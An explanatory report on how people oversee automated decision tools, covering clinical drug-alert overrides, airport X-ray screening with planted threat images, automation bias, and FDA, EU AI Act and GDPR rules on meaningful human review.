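A team that treats every override as proof of a false alarm will count 880 false alarms and 120 useful alerts, close to the true figures of 900 and 100. But it will have classed 40 of the 100 dangerous orders as harmless, and half of the 120 alerts it counted as useful will have been false. To avoid these errors, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the doctor responded to the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes one source. If the patient's record shows that they received the drug before without trouble, the allergy alert was probably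 false, whatever the doctor did with it.

The 50 dangerous orders without an alert don't appear in the feedback, so the team could resolve every complaint and still have a rule that detects only 100 of 150 dangerous orders, or 67%.

Suppose doctors complain most about alerts for short courses of a drug, and the team removes them. This eliminates 480 alerts about harmless prescriptions and 20 about dangerous ones.

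| | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alerts about a dangerous order | 100 (10%) | 80 (16%) |
| Dangerous orders without an alert | 50 | 70 |
| Dangerous orders that doctors correct, if they heed 60% of true alerts | 60 | 48 |

The change halves the number of alerts and raises the share that are correct, so doctors will like it and a dashboard will show an improvement. But if doctors still heed only 60% of true alerts, 12 more dangerous orders will go through each month. They would have to heed 75% to prevent the increase. Reducing alert fatigue might have that effect, but few studies have tested this. A hospital can find out only by measuring how doctors respond to true alerts before and after a change.

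Hospitals can also be too reluctant to remove alerts. McCoy and colleagues note that many keep poor ones because nobody can agree on which to turn off, and that the existing set of alerts isn't necessarily safe. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a sensible compromise. A hospital surveyed its doctors about 35 types of alert, and its patient safety department then removed two that it judged could be dropped with minimal risk. The hospital kept the type that doctors disliked most, a notice that pharmacists had finished checking prescriptions for the day.

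As with the pipeline alarms, a serious enough danger can justify many false alerts. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that for more serious problems, "having false positives is tolerable".

### Whether feedback makes users trust the software

Developers often hope that users will trust a tool more if they can give feedback on it. This could happen because the tool improves, because users learn when it fails, or because they like being asked. Only the first two give users a reason to change how they rely on it.

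Experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey suggest how strong the third effect can be. In 2015 they reported that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they looked for a way to prevent this. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did.

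A little control was enough to get participants to use the algorithm, even though it hadn't improved and being allowed to adjust it gave them no new information about its errors. Using it improved their results because it was better than they were. With a faulty tool, the same sense of control could lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. The experiments are also only a rough guide to override comments, because a participant who adjusts a forecast changes the result immediately, while a doctor's complaint about an alert has no effect until someone repairs the alert.

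Trust can also change without people's decisions getting better or worse. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed simulated lung cases with an AI system that explained its advice in four formats. The format affected how much the doctors trusted the system but not how accurate they were. But their accuracy was above 95% whether the system was more or less reliable, so no format could have improved it much.

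Chu and colleagues, like Lee and See, report that some distrust remains after a tool stops making errors. If so, fixing an alert won't be enough to regain doctors' trust. But in the heart-sound experiment, trust fell far too little while the software was failing. The visibility of the errors may explain the difference. Participants in that experiment never learned the right answers, whereas a doctor can tell at once that an alert is wrong when the patient takes the drug only as eye drops.

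A user who learns a tool's limits may trust it less and still use it better. An eye doctor who understands the cyclosporine fault can dismiss that alert for eye drops and take it seriously for tablets. Once the team has fixed the rule, though, this knowledge is out of date, and a doctor who dismisses the alert out of habit may miss a patient who needs the test. Telling users about a repair therefore rewards them for complaining and also lets them know to stop dismissing the alert out of habit.

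Neither hospital measured trust. McCoy and colleagues report that Clickbusters increased users' engagement, which is believable, but the participants were volunteers already interested in the software. A trial could separate the three effects by giving one group of doctors a repaired alert without telling them, telling a second group about the repair, and giving a third only a polite reply to their comments. If the third group heeded more alerts, whether true or false, the reply would have made them more compliant without better calibrating their trust.

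### Software that learns from its users

A team that edits a rule can read the new version and predict which patients it will affect. This is much harder with a model that learns from data, because retraining it to fix one complaint can change its output for patients the complaint didn't involve.

Some software learns which alerts each prescriber tends to override and suppresses them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such systems have proved feasible only at single sites. The software treats every override as correct, so in the example above it would learn from the 40 mistaken overrides as well as the 840 sound ones. Doctors who override alerts without reading them would also receive the fewest warnings, although they may need them most.

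The error can then become permanent. Once the software has suppressed an alert, nobody can override or accept it, so the software gets no evidence that it was wrong. A hospital could prevent this by continuing to show a small random sample of the suppressed alerts, or by having a pharmacist review some of them without knowing what the doctor did. Either would take time, and showing the alerts would bring back some of the interruptions that the software was meant to remove.

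*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat each update to a model as a formal change. The hospital would set the tests in advance, record who approved the update and be able to restore the old version. To catch new misses, the tests would have to include past cases in which the old version detected a danger, not only those that users complained about.

### Oversight after the software is in use

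Many hospitals may have no such process for AI tools. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which is more than the evidence supports. The article does not name the review or its authors, the review covers only 12 studies, and a hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a research paper.

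*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a British hospital trust, after launching fracture-detection software, studied cases in which clinicians and the software disagreed, and used what it learned to write a checklist for introducing other AI tools. The trust has tried the checklist on a few later projects but hasn't validated it independently.

Hospitals that want to monitor their tools have little practical guidance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that researchers have argued often enough that monitoring is desirable and now need to show how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action. Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where the law applies but nobody has clearly been assigned to monitor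 or correct a tool.

The labour is modest for a large hospital. Clickbusters' leaders spent about 120 hours setting up the programme, and volunteers spent from two to more than 20 hours on their reviews.

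## Airport X-ray screening with planted test images

Users' complaints can reveal needless alerts, but not dangers that both the software and its user missed. To measure misses, many airports use a system that inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other prohibited item into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer (the screener) notices it.

### Why screeners rarely learn of a miss

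*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how a screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether it might contain a prohibited item. If so, staff test the bag for traces of explosives or open it, and the screener can learn whether the suspicion was right. But if a screener clears a bag that does contain a prohibited item, the bag normally leaves with the passenger and nobody finds out. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare, so screeners could become much worse at their job without noticing.

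Rarity also makes people more likely to miss a target. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search for targets in a simulated baggage task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not prevent this, as studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the same effect in radiologists and US airport screeners.

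People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. They also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer objects in each image (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). This problem differs from the one in older vigilance experiments, where the signal soon vanished, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Screeners still get tired, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits them to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

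Wolfe's team later tried seven ways to reduce the effect. Slowing people down didn't help, and neither did having two people search together, much as a second crew member didn't help in Skitka's cockpit study. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

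### How threat image projection works

The system that plants test images is called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at one European airport, where it added a fictional threat to about 2.9% of bag images. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether the item was planted. If the item was planted, the screener examined the image again without it, in case the bag also held a real threat. Otherwise, staff searched the bag. When a screener cleared an image with a planted item, the system recorded a miss.

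The planted images are meant to make targets less rare, give screeners feedback and measure how well they detect threats. But targets are still rare, at 2.9% of bags. In the laboratory research, when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them.

There is little evidence that planting test images improves detection. The closest support comes from Wolfe's bursts, but those made targets common for a while, whereas airports spread planted images thinly across a shift. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, suggest that the feedback motivates screeners, but they infer this from research on other tasks. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers. Two readers are a demanding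 comparison, and test cases might still help a reader who works alone.

### What the scores measure

There is better evidence that planted images measure detection. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners over four years. In nearly 1,200 covert tests run by the airport, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on planted images were more likely to catch these items. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation (0.31) in one data set and none in another. The machines in the newer study had no software for detecting explosives, so its result may not hold for screeners who work with flags.

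A score must also be based on enough images, because some planted items are much easier to spot than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. When planted images appear in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to view about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them.

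A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. Under the formula Buser and colleagues use, a record *k* times as long as one with a reliability of 0.7 has a reliability of 0.7*k* / (1 + 0.7(*k* − 1)). A screener would therefore need about 170 planted images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The airport's screeners saw roughly 410 a year on average, so a manager might need most of a year's results to penalise someone fairly.

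The system at this airport recorded only hits and misses, so screeners could raise their scores by pressing the button more often. Some systems insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so they can also count false alarms.

Planted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 24% had visible editing flaws, 26% showed an unrealistic scene, and 34% had at least one of these problems. If screeners learn to look for editing flaws, their scores will overstate how well they find real threats. But the raters had just spent an hour learning about such flaws and had unlimited time for each image. When asked for a general impression, they rated only 14% as artificial.

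### Flags that a screener may clear

Many scanners now have software that draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In most countries, every flagged bag goes automatically to a second officer for a search. In some, the screener studies the framed area and may clear the flag. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested professional screeners from two airports under both arrangements and without the software. Automatically sending flagged bags for a search gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained the most from the software.

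Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, examined why screeners do worse when they are allowed to clear flags. One simulated tool detected 86% of explosives and flagged 20% of other bags, so about 30% of its flags were correct. Another was set to flag far fewer bags, and about half of its flags were correct. Screeners accepted 28% of the first tool's flags and 48% of the second's, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre involved.

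Screeners often accepted the wrong flags. Those figures look like calibrated trust because the number of flags they accepted was close to the number that were correct. With the first tool, they dismissed about half of the correct flags on the explosives that were hardest to recognise. They still accepted correct flags more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the first tool's false alarms, which would save a busy checkpoint many searches.

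Flags are correct far less often at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of images there contain a simulated explosive, counting planted images and covert tests. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the first tool's flags would be correct. If fewer than half of a tool's flags are correct, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search. With explosives in 1.5% of images, a tool that detects 86% of them would have to flag fewer than 1.3% of harmless bags for at least half of its flags to be correct, so the advice applies to nearly any realistic tool.

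Whether an airport can follow the advice depends on the false alarm rate. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags, but thinks airports could search 5% without more staff. Newer scanners, which use computed tomography (CT), may have false alarm rates below 5%. The case for taking the decision away from the screener gets stronger as the software improves, even though most of its flags would still be false.

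### Threats the software does not flag

Screeners can also rely too much on the absence of a flag. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an experiment with 100 screeners and a simulated tool that detected 75% of explosives and wrongly flagged 9% of other images. On the harder images, screeners ignored many of the tool's flags. They also missed most of the explosives it failed to flag, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

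Both habits are understandable given the odds. Explosives appeared in 4.2% of the images, so about 27% of flags were correct, while only about 1.2% of unflagged images contained an explosive. Nobody in the experiment viewed the harder images without software, so the results can't show how many, if any, of the missed explosives participants would have missed anyway.

A flag can also draw attention away from something else. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners with a tool that looked only for explosives. In some images, it framed a harmless object while a different kind of prohibited item lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners missed more of the harder items in these cases, even though they knew this could happen and had practised on 66 images with feedback.

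In one group, every wrong flag appeared on an image that contained a prohibited item elsewhere. A screener who noticed this could have treated each flag that looked wrong as a reason to search the rest of the image, but the wrong flags evidently distracted screeners more than this clue helped them.

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. This instruction is easy to give, but similar reminders did little to help Skitka's student participants. Automatically diverting the bag to a second officer, which Huegli and colleagues also suggest, is probably safer because that officer examines the bag itself and doesn't depend on the first screener's attention.

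### Bags that nobody views

Software that detects other prohibited items, such as weapons, makes a third arrangement possible, in which screeners see only the images it flags.

| Arrangement | Bag without a flag | Bag with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen clearing | Screener views the image | Screener clears it or sends it for a search |
| Automatic diversion | Screener views the image | Staff search the bag |
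| Alarm-only viewing | No routine viewing | Screener views the image and resolves the flag |

Since April 2023, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) has allowed airports that use explosives detection equipment to have approved software analyse each image instead of having a screener view it. Staff must resolve explosives alarms by screening the bag again with another method, except on some older equipment. They need only resolve other prohibited-item alarms "to the satisfaction of the screener". The law therefore requires something close to automatic diversion for explosives alarms but lets screeners clear the other flags. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), an amendment mainly about matters such as access control and airport supplies, did not change these provisions.

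Airports began using the software on a large scale in 2026. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) reports that Frankfurt Airport introduced it on more than 50 CT scanners in January, after months of testing with the German Federal Police. In July, SeeTrue AI (2026) announced that the US Transportation Security Administration had certified its screening software for use with one type of CT scanner.

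Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* states that on-site staff make the final decisions on how to deal with prohibited items the software detects. The announcement doesn't specify who decides about bags the software doesn't flag or whether staff still view those images, and it gives no detection figures from the trial.

Another manufacturer, Smiths Detection, says its product lets operators "bypass routine image review". Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) had certified the product in April. However, ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is not a certification and that each member state must decide whether to approve the equipment.

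Alarm-only viewing is a filter workflow. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, a 2025 paper, provides data to estimate its effect. An expert reviewed the decisions inspectors and software had made on 33,819 images, 8,627 of which contained contraband. Inspectors had found 90% of the contraband and the software 96%. If inspectors had seen only the flagged images and judged them the same way, they would have found 86%. Searching everything the software flagged, without an inspector viewing the image first, would have kept the software's 96%, but the software had also flagged about 20% of the harmless images.

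These detection rates are probably too high, because the results include no case that both the inspector and the software missed, and the expert may have missed such cases too. Contraband also appeared in about a quarter of the images, far more often than at an airport. Screeners who view only flagged images might take more care over each one, and the makers expect the change to speed up checkpoints.

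The screener's work also changes. Smiths Detection's *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation* describes long periods of low engagement interrupted by difficult decisions with serious consequences. The company sells training and detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Bainbridge predicted the same pattern for process plants in 1983.

Planted images can't fully test a system in which software selects the bags a screener sees. An image inserted after that selection shows whether the screener is paying attention, but not whether the software would have selected the bag. To test both together, someone has to send a real test item through the scanner, as covert testers do.

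### Planting test items in other kinds of review

A hospital could use planted cases to test whether its radiologists still examine scans that the software hasn't flagged. It would show each scan with a known bleed to some radiologists with a flag and to others without one. Suppose they catch 85% of the bleeds when the scans are flagged and 50% when they aren't. The 35-point gap measures how much they depend on the software. Ten radiologists reading 20 planted scans each would provide 100 readings of each kind, enough for a useful estimate of the gap with a margin of error of about 12 points. The hospital could also put false flags on harmless scans to test whether radiologists reject wrong advice.

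The extra work would be modest. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see about three planted ones every two days. But a hospital would have to prepare convincing cases, and a planted bleed must never reach a real patient's record. As at the airport, the system would have to reveal the test as soon as the radiologist responded, which would also give radiologists some feedback on their misses. If the test was an altered scan of a real patient, the system would then have to show the original.

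Planted images may be harder to make realistic in radiology than at an airport. A radiologist may compare a scan with the patient's earlier images and symptoms, and could recognise a planted case because the scan doesn't match them. Radiologists who recognise test cases will take more care over them, and the hospital will overestimate how well they check other scans.

Planting tests is riskier where the correct response is costly. A fake leak alarm would test whether a pipeline controller shuts down the line, but controllers who expect tests might mistake a real alarm for a test, just as the San Pedro Bay controllers mistook theirs for a fault. Unlike a screener, who loses nothing by pressing the button, a controller who suspects a test has a reason to wait. Simulator drills avoid that danger, but controllers in a simulator know they are being tested.

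Staff may also object to being watched, particularly if a low score can reduce their pay or lose them their place on the rota. A hospital that only wants to know whether its review process works could combine everyone's results and give individual scores only to the person concerned. But it could not then identify a radiologist who needs retraining, which is one of the main ways airports use the scores. If it does use individual scores, it would probably need to wait for hundreds of planted cases, based on the reliability figures, and this could take a radiologist about a year at the airport's rate.

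Combined results can also reveal problems that individual staff can't fix. If radiologists miss a larger share of planted bleeds whenever the queue is long, the hospital has evidence that they need more time, and disciplining whoever missed the latest one wouldn't fix the cause.

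## Legal tests for whether a person really decides

Airports plant test images to measure whether screeners are really looking, but legal tests of whether a person decides rarely require such a measurement. US law exempts some clinical software from regulation if a doctor could check the basis for its advice. The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts decisions about people that are made without real human involvement.

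One kind of rule requires software to make review possible, for example by letting a doctor see why it recommends a drug and refuse the recommendation. Another kind requires evidence that review happens, such as proof that doctors consider the reasons before they accept. A hospital can comply fully with the first kind even if its doctors approve every recommendation without reading it.

### The four criteria in US law

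Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in US law, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval to sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test device or monitoring equipment.
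2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

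FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. As guidance, it doesn't bind anyone, but it shows makers which products the agency means to regulate.

The FDA distinguishes a single measurement from a series. It treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, so software that uses it can still fall outside the definition of a device. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them remains a device.

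To let a professional review a recommendation independently, the FDA suggests that the maker disclose four things:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
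- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the record

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record, including the report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The decision isn't urgent and the software doesn't analyse images, but it still fails the test because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, how independent the test data were from the training data, or which factors drove the recommendation. A doctor could accept or reject the list but would have little basis for either choice.

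These disclosures make review possible but don't show that it works. The FDA mentions that some makers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask for evidence that doctors catch wrong recommendations. Disclosure can also make review worse. In the heart-sound experiment, the validation result given to participants may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the failing software.

### Why time-critical software fails

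The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to examine the basis for the advice. It links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. The FDA's examples show that a small difference in a product's purpose or data can change its legal status.

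| The FDA does not intend to regulate software that... | The FDA intends to regulate software that... |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote |
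| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Produces the findings by analysing the image |

The digoxin flag is almost the same as an alert that Partners HealthCare fixed after doctors complained. By contrast, the FDA's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional, even if the software uses only ordinary patient records.

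*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The citation is thin, but newer evidence partly supports the FDA. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the software's influence on the pathology experts they tested.

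The bigger weakness is that the FDA judges how much time a doctor has by the product's intended use. A doctor may have 90 seconds between patients to read a list of treatments that its maker expected to be read in an unhurried consultation. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Having time doesn't ensure good review either. The San Pedro Bay controllers spent more than 13 hours investigating correct alarms and kept restarting the pumps.

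### What changed from the 2022 guidance

In 2022, the FDA required qualifying software to offer a list of options. Software that gave a single recommendation didn't qualify, even if only one treatment made sense. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

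Cooley describes this as the FDA accepting that software with a single recommendation can fall outside the definition of a device. Covington's reading is closer to the text. The FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and has only chosen not to act on it in these cases, so it could reverse that choice without new legislation. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate.

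The change extends the lenient treatment of software that narrows the choice to a few options (level 3 on the ten-level scale of automation) to software that suggests one (level 4). The old rule encouraged developers to pad lists with options no doctor would choose, which wouldn't have made review more independent. But a single suggestion gives the doctor nothing to compare it with, and the developer now decides when only one option is appropriate.

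The FDA also changed the grounds for its objection to time-critical software. In 2022 it treated urgency as a reason to conclude that software did more than recommend. It now treats urgency mainly as an obstacle to independent review, which is a more natural basis for the objection. According to Covington, the practical effect is about the same. The revised guidance also puts more weight on usability, advising makers to show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

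### Drug warnings and image analysis

A notice that two drugs interact can meet all four criteria. The software compares the patient's medication list with published information about the drugs, and the doctor can look up the same information. Software that analyses a mammogram fails the first criterion, however thoroughly the radiologist reviews its output.

The Cures Act gives an odd result if we use it to test who decides. In the German screening programme, radiologists recorded their own judgment before the safety net could raise an alert, and they rejected about half of the alerts. That is much stronger evidence of independent judgment than a doctor's click on a drug warning, yet of the two, only the screening software is a regulated device.

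The rule is better understood as dividing the work of checking between the regulator and the doctor. Congress leaves the checking to the doctor when the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but if the software interprets an image, the regulator also examines the software. Detection rates for head CT software are published because its makers had to submit evidence to the FDA. Classifying a product as a device therefore doesn't imply that its user has no real say in the decision.

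This division of responsibility works only if doctors do the checking that the law leaves to them. They override most drug interaction alerts, sometimes wrongly. The independent-review criterion guards against relying too heavily on software but not against dismissing correct warnings, which may be the more common problem with software that meets the criterion.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

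The AI Act places its main oversight duty on the companies that make high-risk systems, called providers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
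- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The cockpit and heart-sound experiments cast doubt on how much some of these abilities will achieve. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could fail, and most of the heart-sound participants did not notice that the software had got worse. A provider could meet every item on the list and still supply software whose failures most users don't notice.

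The power to stop a system also depends on the employer. The pipeline controllers had that power, but their training and supervision encouraged them to start pumping again.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is more demanding than adding a second person to a crew, which did not help in Skitka's experiment, but the article doesn't explicitly require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

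### What Article 26 requires of employers

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, stresses that deployers must also give these people proper support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

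These duties address the conditions of real review more directly than Article 14 does, because a provider cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limits, and testing for compliance will be hard too.

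McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to provide a competent overseer or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act allows authorities to fine deployers that neglect their duties. The complaint about method is fair, because an authority can ask for training records and a job description but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the overseer makes any difference.

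Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

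The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes its changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment arrangements. It also weakens a duty that would have supported oversight. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

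The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended only to assist users or improve efficiency. As in the US, the maker's description of the product's purpose can therefore affect which rules apply, even if workers come to depend on it for safety.

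The Act covers safety-critical work unevenly. Its list of critical infrastructure includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not oil. Airport screening equipment falls under separate aviation law, so Article 14 affects it only if the EU writes similar requirements into aviation rules.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

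The simplest cases have no human reviewer. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the Dutch authority, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

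The Court of Justice of the EU decided a harder case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

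The court rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA did automatically, by profiling. It also held that the score significantly affected the woman, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

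The court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The outcome depends on how people use the software's output rather than on the formal order of events, so the ruling is much closer to a test of actual review than Article 14 is.

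The judgment concerned credit, and its reasoning does not automatically apply to hospitals. A hospital that runs its own triage software is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. Many safety decisions, such as whether to restart a pipeline, also concern things rather than people, so data protection law does not help settle who made them.

It is also hard to measure how strongly someone draws on a score. How often the person agrees with the software could mislead a court, because a high rate of agreement can simply mean that the software is good. In the German breast screening study, radiologists agreed with about 95% of the software's "normal" tags, but any competent reader would have cleared most of those women. Frequent disagreement is easier to interpret, as when the Swedish radiologists declined to recall most of the women the software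 specially flagged.

Suppose reviewers in two hospital departments agree with their software on 95% of cases. Managers then plant 100 wrong outputs in each department. Reviewers in the first department correct 90 of them, and reviewers in the second correct 10. Although both departments had the same agreement rate, the software effectively makes the decisions only in the second.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

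The UK rewrote its version of the GDPR's rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rule has applied since February 2026. Under it, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, because a complicated profile can be hard for a reviewer to challenge.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should:

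- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects reviewers to check every decision, and the review must come before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Helping to design the software doesn't count as involvement either. The organisation should record how the person was involved.

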